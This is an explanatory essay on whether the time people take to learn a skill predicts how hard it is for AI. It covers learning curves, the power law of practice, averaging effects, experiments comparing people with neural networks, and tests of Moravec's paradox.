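# Predicting how AI systems acquire skills from how people learn them

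## What a learning curve is, for a person and for a machine

People often guess how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will master a skill from how long humans take to learn it. Chess and walking are the standard example of how this can mislead. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot walked as dependably as a two-year-old, even though infants learn to walk in months and a chess master needs years of play and study. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such reversals in the 1980s, and they are now called Moravec's paradox.

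One bad prediction points to a problem in how people state the guess, though it doesn't settle whether the guess is useful in general. The words "hard", "learn" and "fast" can each refer to several quantities, so a forecast can go wrong simply because the forecaster measures one quantity in the person and a different one in the machine.

The usual tool for such comparisons is the learning curve, a plot of performance on a task against the experience, time or resources a learner has spent on it. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the subject in machine learning, traces the concept to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied human memory in the nineteenth century. By 1899 the psychologists Bryan and Harter were studying the progress of telegraph operators. In *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, Roessingh and Hilburn (2000) list what researchers have since come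 to expect when someone learns a complex skill: scores fluctuate at first, improvement slows after the first few attempts but continues for a very long time, and there are plateaus that look like the limit of performance but aren't.

### What "hard for people" can mean

The most obvious measure is how much practice a person needs. The psychologist John Anderson (1982) wrote that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to acquire. The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which trains US diplomats, finds that an English speaker usually needs 600 to 750 class hours to reach a professional standard in a language such as Spanish, and 2,200 in Japanese. Chess masters commonly report something like 10,000 hours of practice, though some need only a third of that and others twice as much.

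A different measure is the time a skilled person takes to do the task once. This can be very short even when the skill takes a great deal of practice, as when a chess master sees a strong move in a few seconds. It can also be long when the task needs little training. Copying out a telephone directory by hand would take a literate adult weeks, but needs no training beyond primary school.

Another measure is the share of people who ever acquire a skill. Nearly everyone learns to walk, but very few people become chess masters. Some of those who fall short have practised for longer than most masters did, so the share who succeed adds information that hours of practice don't provide. For abilities that nobody sets out to teach, researchers usually record the age at which children acquire them.

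Walking is one of the easiest skills when measured by age of acquisition, but not when measured by practice. The World Health Organization's *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States, and estimated that healthy children first walk alone between 8.2 months (the 1st percentile) and 17.6 months (the 99th). *How Do You Learn to Walk?* reports that infants of 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour in free play. An infant who kept that up for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall a hundred times daily, and would take more than 400,000 steps in a month. Japanese also looks easy by age of acquisition, since a child in Osaka speaks it before starting school, but an American diplomat needs 88 weeks of classes.

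The comparison of chess with walking mixes two of these measures, age and length of practice. It counts the months for walking from birth and the years for chess from when the player took up the game.

### What it means for an AI system to learn

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training uses data or feedback to change the weights so that the model performs better. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Many then go through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. In chess, the reward can be based on who won under the rules, and in programming, on whether the code passes a set of tests. A rule, program or simulator that can check a result reliably and with little effort is called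 a verifier. Essay quality has no verifier, so a person or another model has to judge it.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota 2, is a well-documented case of improvement within one training run. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* how the system learned by playing itself. In 80% of games the newest version of the network played both sides, and in the rest it played against an older version. It earned reward for winning and for steps along the way, such as collecting resources, and training adjusted its roughly 159 million weights accordingly. The run began in June 2018. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That percentage probably overstates its skill a little, because the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games counted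 as wins, though players often quit games they are losing. The system also played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

When a model learns during use, its weights stay fixed. It does better because of material in its context, such as instructions, a few worked examples, a user's corrections or notes from an earlier attempt. If that material is removed, the improvement disappears. A new employee working from the office manual is in a similar position, except that the employee's brain also changes, so they eventually no longer need some of the manual.

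Reports that AI has "learned" to do something often compare one model with its successor, which a company has typically trained with different data, more computation and better methods. A chart of the best score by release date shows the progress of a research field, which depends partly on its budgets, rather than the learning curve of a single model. The closest human equivalent is the fall in the world marathon record over a century, which doesn't show how quickly one runner improves with training. Only improvement within a training run and learning during use resemble what a person does when learning a skill.

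A system's improvement can reflect both its own training and its designers' research, as it did with OpenAI Five. Over the system's ten months of training, the engineers changed the network, the training process or the version of the game about once every two weeks. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so they carried over the learned weights using a set of techniques they called surgery. Berner and colleagues report more than twenty such operations.

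A further difficulty is prior knowledge, which is whatever a learner brings to a task from evolution, earlier life or earlier training. People and machines seldom learn a task entirely from scratch. Infants learn to walk with legs and a nervous system that evolution has fitted for walking. A language model approaches a new programming problem with everything it learned in pretraining. OpenAI Five was not pretrained on text, but its engineers built their knowledge of Dota 2 into it. They gave it the state of the game as arrays of numbers, where a person sees pixels on a screen. They also wrote fixed rules for the order in which its characters bought items, and used their knowledge of the game to choose the rewards.

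### Choosing the horizontal axis

To say that one learner is faster than another, we have to choose what to count, such as trials, hours of practice, amount of data, computation, money or calendar time.

Whether OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 faster than a person depends on whether learning is measured in calendar time or hours of play. OpenAI put the system's experience at about 45,000 years, accumulated in ten months by playing many games in parallel. If a human professional reached the top after five years and 10,000 hours of play, the machine would have learned six times faster in calendar time. But 45,000 years is about 394 million hours, so the professional would have needed about 39,000 times fewer hours of play. The person would therefore have far better sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level.

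The right axis depends on the question. Calendar time matters for predicting when a machine will be able to compete, provided that copies of the game can run side by side. Where experience is slow or expensive, as with a robot that breaks when it falls, hours of experience matter more. Computation is harder to use for comparisons with people. Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's total at about 770 petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for 770 days, but there is no agreed way to express a professional player's practice in that unit.

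The same problem arises when comparing machines with each other. A researcher can plot performance against the number of different examples a system has received, or against the number of passes it has made over a fixed set. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) treats these as related but distinct, much as reading ten books once differs from reading one book ten times. *The Shape of Learning Curves* uses "training curve" for performance during training and "learning curve" for performance against the amount of data, but acknowledges that many practitioners use "learning curve" for both.

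Even when everyone agrees on the axis, which learner does better can depend on the point chosen along it. Two curves may cross, so that one method does better with little data and another with a lot. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) therefore recommends that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to rank methods, cover several sample sizes. Comparing a person with a machine at a single point can likewise give a ranking that reverses elsewhere on the axis.

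The width of the measuring interval also affects the shape of the curve. Roessingh and Hilburn imagine a telegraph operator who trains for ten hours. Counting correct signals in two-hour periods gives five points, which may rise steadily, while counting in five-minute periods gives 120 points, which may include dips, peaks and plateaus. The choice of interval alone can determine whether the operator appears to be still learning in the sixth hour.

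### The power law of practice

The best-known formula for a human learning curve is the power law of practice. Psychologists had noticed the regularity by the 1920s, and in 1981 the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that it held across a very wide range of tasks. In its general form it reads

T = A + B(N + E)^(−a)

T is the time a person takes on the Nth repetition of the task. A is the time the task would still take after unlimited practice, because of limits such as how fast fingers can move. B is the additional time that practice can remove, measured on the first attempt of someone with no earlier experience. E is the person's earlier experience, expressed as an equivalent number of repetitions. The exponent a is the learning rate, which usually lies between 0 (no improvement) and 1.

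With A and E both zero, the law reduces to T = BN^(−a). If a = 0.4 and the first attempt takes 100 seconds, each halving of the time requires multiplying the total number of repetitions by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7. The learner gets down to 50 seconds at around the sixth attempt, 25 seconds at the 32nd, 12.5 at the 181st and 6.25 at the 1,024th. Improvement never quite stops, but each further halving soon requires a very large amount of practice.

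Roessingh and Hilburn restate the law in terms of time spent practising instead of number of attempts. Later attempts are shorter, so more of them fit into an hour. The total time after N attempts grows roughly as N^(1−a). With a = 0.4, a learner who has already made many attempts needs 5.7 times as many repetitions to halve the time per attempt, but only about 2.8 times as much practice time. With a = 0.5, attempts per hour rise nearly linearly with practice time, and above 0.5 they accelerate, even though the same learner shows diminishing returns when time per attempt is plotted against the number of attempts.

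In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) offered an explanation for why practice follows such a curve. Their example was a laboratory task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which a person presses the buttons that match whichever lights are on. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and people's times followed the power law over more than 75,000 trials. On their theory, a person gradually stores groups of lights and responses as single units, or chunks, and handles a chunk faster than its separate parts. Small chunks are often useful, since any two given lights are both on in about a quarter of the patterns, but a chunk that covers all ten lights helps with only one pattern in 1,023. If people form chunks at a steady rate, each new one saves time less often than those before it. A simplified simulation of this process over 72,633 trials also produced a power law, so chunking is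 sufficient to explain the curve, at least for this task, though other mechanisms might produce the same curve.

Roessingh and Hilburn had hoped to use the power law in flight simulators, to forecast a trainee's later performance from the early trials. Published studies reported that the law accounted for 90 to 100% of the variation in people's times, but Roessingh found its predictions weak in a training experiment with complex perceptual and motor skills. He and Hilburn attribute the discrepancy partly to how the fit was measured. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers had generally fitted that line and reported how close the points lay to it. But a logarithmic scale compresses long times. When the prediction is 50 seconds, an attempt that takes 75 looks like a smaller miss than one that takes 25, though both are off by 25 seconds. An error that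 looks slight on the graph can therefore be large in seconds. Roessingh and Hilburn conclude that Newell and Rosenbloom had probably measured the fit of the straight line rather than of the law itself. Later work has also questioned the curve's shape. *Refining the Law of Practice* favours a delayed exponential curve in most of the tasks it covers.

The law also describes only the speed of someone who can already do a task to a fixed standard and who sets their own pace. For example, a pilot who flies circuits under instructions from air traffic control will take much the same time on every lap, however much their flying improves. The law also leaves out the step from being unable to do a task to being able to do it, which most forecasts about AI concern.

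Machine learning has power laws too, including the neural scaling laws that relate a language model's error to its size, data and computation. Similar curves don't make learners comparable, partly because the learners can differ in E, their earlier experience. If a second person starts the 100-second task above with earlier experience worth 31 repetitions, they complete the first attempt in 25 seconds and don't halve that time until the 150th. The novice starts at 100 seconds and halves that time in about six attempts. The novice's steeper curve makes them seem the faster learner, though the experienced person is faster at every attempt. A pretrained model also has a head start on a new task, as in a sense does an infant about to walk, but nobody knows how to express what either starts with as a number of repetitions.

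## How human and machine learning curves are compared

Earlier experience changes both the height and the steepness of a learning curve, so an experimenter who compares a person with a machine has to control for it. The usual method is to invent a task that is new to both. The experimenter then keeps the learning conditions as similar as possible, including what each learner sees, how many examples it gets, what feedback it receives after an answer and when learning stops.

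The two curves show each learner's starting level, rate of improvement and final level, and the number of trials each needed to reach a criterion, such as 75% correct. The starting level helps check whether a learner is new to the task, since a new learner should begin at chance. The other measures can favour different learners. One learner may reach 75% first and stay there, while another reaches it later and goes on to 95%. A learner who never reaches 75% has no trials-to-criterion score, so an average of those scores leaves out the worst learners unless the experimenter accounts for them.

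### An experiment with black and white grids

*Human vs. supervised machine learning* (Kühl, Goutier and colleagues, 2020) compared 44 people with three standard algorithms. Each item was a three-by-three grid of black and white squares, and a hidden rule made some grids true and the rest false. There were four rules: at least one all-black diagonal, at least one all-black row, exactly five black squares, or mirror symmetry about the middle row or column. In each round a player received five more labelled grids and then labelled five new ones. Earlier examples stayed on the screen and people could take notes, so they didn't have to memorise the grids. For each rule, people played ten rounds and saw 50 labelled grids, while the algorithms played twenty rounds and saw 100.

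Whether people or algorithms learned faster depended on the rule. When the rule was exactly five black squares, people scored 90% or more after 15 examples, while all three algorithms were still at chance after 100. People also did better on symmetry. On rows, people did better for the first 50 examples, but algorithms with 55 or more did about as well as people with 50. On diagonals, one of the algorithms, a decision tree, beat people at nine of the ten points where both had seen the same number of examples.

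The diagonal rule suits a decision tree, which sorts items by testing one feature at a time, because both diagonals pass through the centre and so every true grid has a black centre square. Half the grids in each game were true, and a player who looked only at the centre would label about 82% of all grids correctly. People did worst on this rule, perhaps because squares that touch only at their corners don't look like a line. Students can easily count to five, but logistic regression, another of the algorithms, gives each square a fixed weight, so it can't represent a rule under which a fifth black square makes a grid true and a sixth makes it false. A different choice of four rules could have reversed the overall result.

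People's scores barely improved after 20 examples. Kühl and colleagues suggest that working memory was overloaded and that people were getting tired. The averaged curves also fit a simpler explanation, that some people had worked out the rule and the rest were guessing. If four people in five knew the rule and the fifth was guessing, the group would score 90% until one of the guessers found the rule. A group would also score 90% if everyone labelled nine grids in ten correctly. One person's answers in one round do little to distinguish these cases, because with five grids to label there are only six possible scores.

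### The effect of averaging

Psychologists average scores across people because individual scores are noisy, but the average can have a shape that no individual curve has. The power law of practice is the best-known example. Newell and Rosenbloom averaged each of their 15 data sets across participants, and a power law fitted all 15 better than an exponential curve did. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to each person separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential curve fitted better for most people.

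When learning follows an exponential curve, each trial achieves the same fraction of the improvement still possible, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks with practice, as if the ability to learn were declining.

Averaging can turn exponential curves into a power law. Suppose that a learner's error after N trials is e^(−rN), so that everyone starts at 100% error and r is the learner's own rate. Suppose also that the rates vary from learner to learner according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. Its density is

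b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a)

where Γ(a) is a number that depends only on a. To get the average error, we multiply each learner's error by this density and integrate over all values of r:

∫ e^(−rN) b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a) dr

The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+N)r). What remains has the form of another gamma density, with b + N in place of b, except that it has the factor b^a where that density would need (b+N)^a to integrate to 1. The average error is therefore

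(b/(b+N))^a

This is the general power law from the previous section, with b replacing E, the learner's earlier experience. Yet each learner follows an exponential. A researcher who fitted the power law to the group would conclude that the learners had started with b trials' worth of practice, when none of them had any.

With a = 1 and b = 10, for example, the mean rate is 0.1. The group's average error is 50% after 10 trials, 25% after 30 and 12.5% after 70, so each halving takes longer than the last. But a learner whose own rate is 0.1 halves their error about every seven trials and has an error below 0.1% by trial 70. The average error falls more and more slowly because the fast learners finish early and the slow ones account for a growing share of the remaining error.

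Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, give this derivation and show that no other distribution of rates produces exactly the same curve. But the average also soon approaches a power law under several other distributions, such as rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or rates that follow half of a bell curve. Researchers can therefore infer little from the curve's shape about how the learners differ. In simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes, a power law fitted better than an exponential with more than a few participants. The same effect can appear in one person's data if a researcher averages over foreign words that the person learns at different rates.

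Later work has mostly supported the exponential for individuals. *Refining the Law of Practice* reanalyzed the 17 data sets with a method that accounts for some formulas being more flexible than others. An exponential was best in 15 of them, and in 11 of those it included a delay before learning sped up. The choice of formula can change a forecast substantially. For one person learning a complicated sequence of key presses, the exponential gave a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after unlimited practice. The power law gave 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, neither of which is plausible.

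Even a delayed exponential may be too simple. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined end to end fit the curves better than a single one. Performance typically dipped at a join and then rose above its earlier level, as one would expect when someone replaces a familiar method with a better one. *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling* reports that there is still little agreement among studies about which formula best fits learning curves.

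Some individual learning looks abrupt. In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that an animal often goes from hardly responding to responding fully within a few trials, and that the gradual curve in textbooks comes from averaging animals that make the jump at different times. Justin Harris later fitted curves to individual rats that were learning when to approach a food dispenser. Many rats began responding late, but their responses then increased fairly gradually. The data were fitted just as well by a curve in which learning grows smoothly from the first trial and the rat responds only once its learning passes a threshold. If that is right, an observer who sees no response will underestimate how much the rat has learned.

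Thresholds also affect scores that count right and wrong answers. As Kornell and Bjork (2025) point out in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, the percentage of items that a person recalls can fall quickly or slowly even if every memory fades at a constant rate. The percentage falls fastest when many memories are close to the point where recall fails. Similarly, when each of an AI system's answers is marked right or wrong, a sudden rise in its score may mean only that many items were of similar difficulty.

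Researchers can get around the averaging problem by fitting each learner separately, or by using a hierarchical model, which estimates a curve for each person and uses the rest of the group's data to make that estimate less noisy. They can also align the curves at the trial where each learner reaches the criterion, instead of at the first trial, so that a sudden improvement stays sudden in the average.

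### Why a network's curve looks smooth

A neural network's curve is usually an average too, but over many kinds of problem. A language model's curve typically plots loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers average the loss over thousands or millions of predictions, some of which require grammar and others arithmetic or knowledge of a particular fact.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth decline in loss is the sum of many sudden drops. They assume that a network either has or lacks each skill, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose the kth skill is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that lacking a skill raises the loss by the same amount whenever it is needed. A network with the first n skills then has an avoidable loss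 proportional to the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k greater than n, which is approximately n^(−α)/α. The avoidable loss therefore falls as a power law in the number of skills, even though the network gains each one all at once. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, this loss also falls as a power law in the size of the network.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial problems they had designed to fit it. In each problem, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Some problems came up far more often than others. Loss on each problem stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

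The evidence from real language models was mixed. The researchers looked at about 10 million predictions by Pythia, a family of models of different sizes. For some predictions, loss fell sharply at one model size. More often, it fell at several sizes, which fits the proposal only if most predictions draw on several skills.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) later tested the idea in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, training a network on 64 problems of the same general kind. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median problem, and the network tended to learn frequent problems earlier. On one of the problems they built to require two skills, loss fell halfway when the network acquired the first skill, stayed there, and fell again when it acquired the other. They cite a 2026 analysis by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split a language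 model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the original proposal usually treats skills as independent and so leaves out how one skill builds on another. Minniti and colleagues include such dependencies in their version.

The evidence that a model's smooth learning curve comes from averaging over many skills is strong for problems that researchers have built out of separate skills, but only suggestive for ordinary text. A group of people and a language model may both produce a power law, but the people's curve can come from averaging over fast and slow learners and the model's from averaging over common and rare skills, so the shared shape isn't evidence that they learn in the same way. Forecasters also can't tell from a smooth decline in total loss when a model will acquire a particular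 skill.

### People and networks learning new objects

Vision experiments come closest to training people and networks in the same way. For *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) collected about 371,000 trials from people learning to recognise unfamiliar three-dimensional objects. In the main experiment, a person saw one of two objects for about a fifth of a second, pressed a key to identify it, and found out whether the answer was right. No image appeared twice, so people had to recognise the objects from new angles and against new backgrounds.

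People's average accuracy over 64 pairs of objects rose from 50% on the first trial to 65% on the second. It reached 75% after about four examples and 87% after 100 trials. Some pairs remained difficult, and accuracy on the hardest tenth averaged about 65%.

Lee and DiCarlo then tried to reproduce these 64 curves with 2,408 models. Each model used the fixed output of one layer from a network already trained to classify photographs. A simple learning rule adjusted only how the model chose between the two objects, using the same right-or-wrong feedback that people received. The best 1% of models differed from the human curves by about 8 percentage points. Even a perfect model would have differed by about 5, because of noise in the human data. All 2,408 models were statistically distinguishable from people. The human curves were averages over about 50 people for each pair, so the results show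 that the best models roughly matched the group in which pairs were hard and how quickly accuracy improved, but not whether any individual learns as the models do.

*Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) tracked how well people and six neural networks classified new images as they learned to sort computer-generated objects into three families. Both went through the same 36 training images six times with feedback, and after each pass they were tested on 51 new images without feedback. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a rough substitute for an adult's visual experience.

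By the end, people classified 75% of the new images correctly. The three older networks peaked at an average of 75% and the three newer ones at 83%. People and networks gained about the same test accuracy per training image. But while people were learning, they did almost equally well on familiar and new images, with an average gap of 0.2 percentage points. The networks did better on the images they had trained on, by 5 to 26 points. Newer or larger networks didn't reliably have a smaller gap.

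Huber and colleagues based the human figures on seven of the twelve participants, leaving out one who started above chance and four who showed no clear improvement. If those four finished at chance, including them would lower the final human score from 75% to about 60%. The comparison also gave the networks some advantage, because it used each one's best test score and some had got worse by the sixth pass. The measure of data efficiency counts the 36 new images but not the photographs used in pretraining. The experiment supports the conclusion that a network with good visual training can learn a few new categories from about as many images as a person who succeeds at the task.

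### Comparing what each side finds difficult

Prior knowledge and noise can raise or lower a whole curve, so some researchers compare which problems are easier for each learner. The classic test comes from Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961). It uses eight objects that cover every combination of three two-valued features, such as size (large or small), color (black or white) and shape (square or triangular). The learner must discover how the experimenter divided the objects into two groups of four. There are six ways to divide them, not counting those that differ only by exchanging one feature for another or swapping a feature's two values.

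In Type I, one feature decides the group, so all the black objects might belong together. Type II depends on a combination of two features, so black squares and white triangles might go in one group, and white squares and black triangles in the other. Types III, IV and V can each be learned as a rule with exceptions. In Type VI, changing any one feature moves an object to the other group, and people generally have to memorise the objects one by one. Adults find Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

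A model of human learning should reproduce this order as well as the overall number of errors. But *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) points out that the order appears only when adults sort objects whose features are easy to tell apart. A different order appears when the features blend together, as the brightness and saturation of a colour do. A network that departs from the usual order may therefore represent the objects differently.

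Training can bring a network close to the human order. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network that was first trained on concepts made from logical rules and then largely followed the human order, though Type II was harder than Type III for some versions. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues used a language model to write about 10,000 realistic sorting problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. They trained a network on these until it could learn a new problem from examples alone, with its weights fixed. The network's errors on the six types resembled people's. A similar network trained on problems from a hand-designed formula didn't show the human pattern.

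This suggests that the human order may come partly from the kinds of problem people usually meet. However, Jagadish and colleagues set the amount of randomness in each network's answers to match the human error rates as closely as possible, so the relative difficulty of the six types is better evidence than the height of the curves.

There is little evidence on how language models themselves learn the six types. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same research, used a later experiment in which people learned Types I to IV. A language model predicted their choices less well than the specially trained network did. This result doesn't show how hard each type was for the language model, because a model can learn all four types quickly and still predict people's mistakes poorly. The result also predates current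 models.

Another method is to change the training of people and networks in the same way and see whether the effects agree. Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*, did this with 200 people, who watched clouds of moving coloured dots. As in Type II, the right answer depended on a combination of features. Yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down needed one key, and the other two combinations needed a second key. The people were split into four groups of fifty. One group had trials that went from easy to hard, one had hard trials throughout, and one had easy and hard trials in random order. The fourth saw mostly one half of the combinations at first and mostly the other half later, an order the researchers had designed to impair learning in a network.

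The researchers also simulated 10,000 small networks for each training order, using an abstract version of the task. Both people and networks did better on a final set of hard trials after training from easy to hard than after training at constant or random difficulty, and the order designed to impair learning did impair it. The networks received numbers where people saw dots, so the results can't establish whether people or networks learned faster, but they show that both respond to training order in similar ways.

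Scores during training can also be misleading, as in these simulations. At the end of training in the order designed to impair learning, 99.97% of the networks scored above 65% correct on their training trials. None reached that level on the final test, and 10,000 further units of training on hard trials didn't bring them above chance.

### Performance, competence and fairness

A learner can get a low score because it hasn't learned the task, or because something prevents it from showing what it has learned. Linguists call the underlying ability competence and the observable behaviour performance. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people and machines often confuse the two. He recommended putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

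In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, people saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise. This brings human vision closer to a network that processes an image in a single pass, but someone who would have recognised the object after a longer look counts as wrong. Kühl and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their algorithms. One was a small neural network, a type that can in principle learn to count, yet it never learned the rule about five black squares. Possible reasons they give are the small number of examples and unsuitable default settings. They had done little to tune the settings because tuning needs many examples and the task supplied few, and they add that people had no chance to rehearse either. The choice is reasonable, but it means the result doesn't show what such networks can learn.

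Unequal prior knowledge is harder to correct. People came to the grid experiment already able to count and recognise symmetry, while the algorithms started every game from nothing. People's scores also varied with the order of the games, perhaps because they carried something over from one game to the next, which the algorithms could not do. Experimenters can narrow the gap by using invented objects or pretraining the network, as Huber and colleagues did. They can also remove the human advantage by disguising familiar objects. Kühl and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which this made people drastically worse at a video game. None of these methods makes the two starting points equal, but comparing their results can show how much the outcome depends on prior knowledge.

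People and machines may also receive different information from formally the same item. In the grid experiment, people saw a picture, in which a row or a line of symmetry can stand out at once, while the algorithms received nine separate numbers and no information about which squares were neighbours. Conditions can also vary among people. Lee and DiCarlo ran their experiment online, where screens and viewing distances differ, so they repeated part of it in a laboratory with eye tracking and participants' heads held still, and found similar results.

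Motivation and fatigue affect only the human curve. Kühl and colleagues paid people between €7 and €16, depending on their rank within the session, and Huber and colleagues offered anyone who scored above 70% the chance of a $15 cafeteria voucher. Payment encourages effort but doesn't stop people getting tired. Kühl and colleagues put the four rules in a random order for each person so that fatigue wouldn't mainly affect one rule. But within each game, people are always more tired in the later rounds, so the end of the human curve may understate what they had learned. Shorter sessions and rest breaks would reduce this effect.

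Learners who drop out cause a different distortion. Four of the 44 people in the grid experiment didn't finish all the games within the hour, and a time limit like this tends to remove slow learners. Experimenters can reduce the problem by setting exclusion rules in advance and publishing results both with and without the excluded people. The same practices should apply to machines, because a researcher who discards failed training runs also gets a curve for only the successful learners.

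## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

A learning curve covers only one task. To find out whether human difficulty predicts AI difficulty, we need to rate many tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines. Moravec's paradox is the best-known claim about how the two ratings compare. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level at checkers or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

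Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensation and movement hold a billion years of experience of the world. This makes us all "prodigious olympians" at seeing and moving, so we don't notice how much those skills involve. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it feels hard because humans haven't yet become good at it, rather than because it is especially hard in itself.

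This explains why people misjudge their own skills. Applying it to machines requires a further assumption, that whatever took evolution a long time will also take engineers a long time. Moravec also compared only a few skills, but people now often take his paradox to mean that whatever is hard for humans is easy for computers, and the reverse. If that were true, human difficulty would be an excellent predictor of AI difficulty, only in reverse, whereas it would be useless if the two were unrelated.

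### Variation between people as a clue

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024), Ege Erdil agrees with much of Moravec's explanation but thinks that a skill's age isn't enough to explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that being good at communication brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it, so there was little evolutionary pressure to improve it until humans developed culture. On his account, the skills that are hardest for machines to match should be both old and very important for survival and reproduction. He thinks evolution refined the brain's design and its way of learning, since the genome is too small to store the skills themselves.

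Erdil then argues that people vary little in skills that evolution has refined for a long time. Nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's for genetic reasons, but two people's productivity in mathematical research could easily differ that much. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so a skill that everyone has to about the same degree looks easy. This makes chess seem harder than language, and language harder than muscle control, but Erdil believes the true order is the reverse.

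This gives Erdil a forecasting rule. Among people with equal training time, the wider the gap between the median performer and the best, the earlier AI should automate the task. The condition about training is hard to meet, because the best performers in most fields have also practised the most. A narrow gap can also mean that everyone is equally bad. Hardly anyone can read a supermarket barcode by eye, so the median person is close to the best, yet scanners have read barcodes since the 1970s. Erdil says the rule doesn't always work well and offers it as one signal among many.

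In December 2024 he listed the work he expected AI to automate, partly or fully, before most other work:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that someone can do remotely

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer. By late 2026 the order looks broadly right. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions, although engineers still direct and review the work. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, while plumbing and car repair remain manual jobs. Research as a whole is more mixed. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none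 did any task as well as Epoch would expect from an employee.

However, that record is weak evidence for the rule about variation. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can check much of the work, which would favour early automation however much people's performance varies. Erdil had also chosen software partly because there was so much code to train on. He thought the gap between typical and top performers was wider in management than in software engineering, so variation alone would have led him to put management first.

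### The tasks nobody mentions

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He says a test would require measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. Choosing the sample is difficult because AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks they find interesting.

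Tasks attract attention when they are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. Football is a good test of progress because people can play it easily but machines struggle with it. Searching the web is hard for people, so an AI system that does it easily makes a good product. Other tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve thousands of these without anyone remarking on it. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs and reading undeciphered ancient scripts, also seldom come up, because researchers make little progress on them.

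An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a complete list of tasks had 100 entries, divided like this:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 40 | 10 |
| **Hard for people** | 10 | 40 |

For a table like this, we get the correlation by multiplying the two cells where people and AI agree, subtracting the product of the two where they differ, and dividing by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. Here that is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50), or 0.6, which makes human difficulty a fairly good guide to AI difficulty.

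If we drop the 80 tasks on which people and AI agree, each of the remaining 20 is easy for one and hard for the other, so the correlation is −1. It would be −1 whatever the numbers in the two dropped cells were, so we can't infer the full table's correlation from a list of striking reversals. Even if researchers remember one in twenty of the unsurprising tasks, the cells hold 2, 10, 10 and 2, and the correlation is −0.67.

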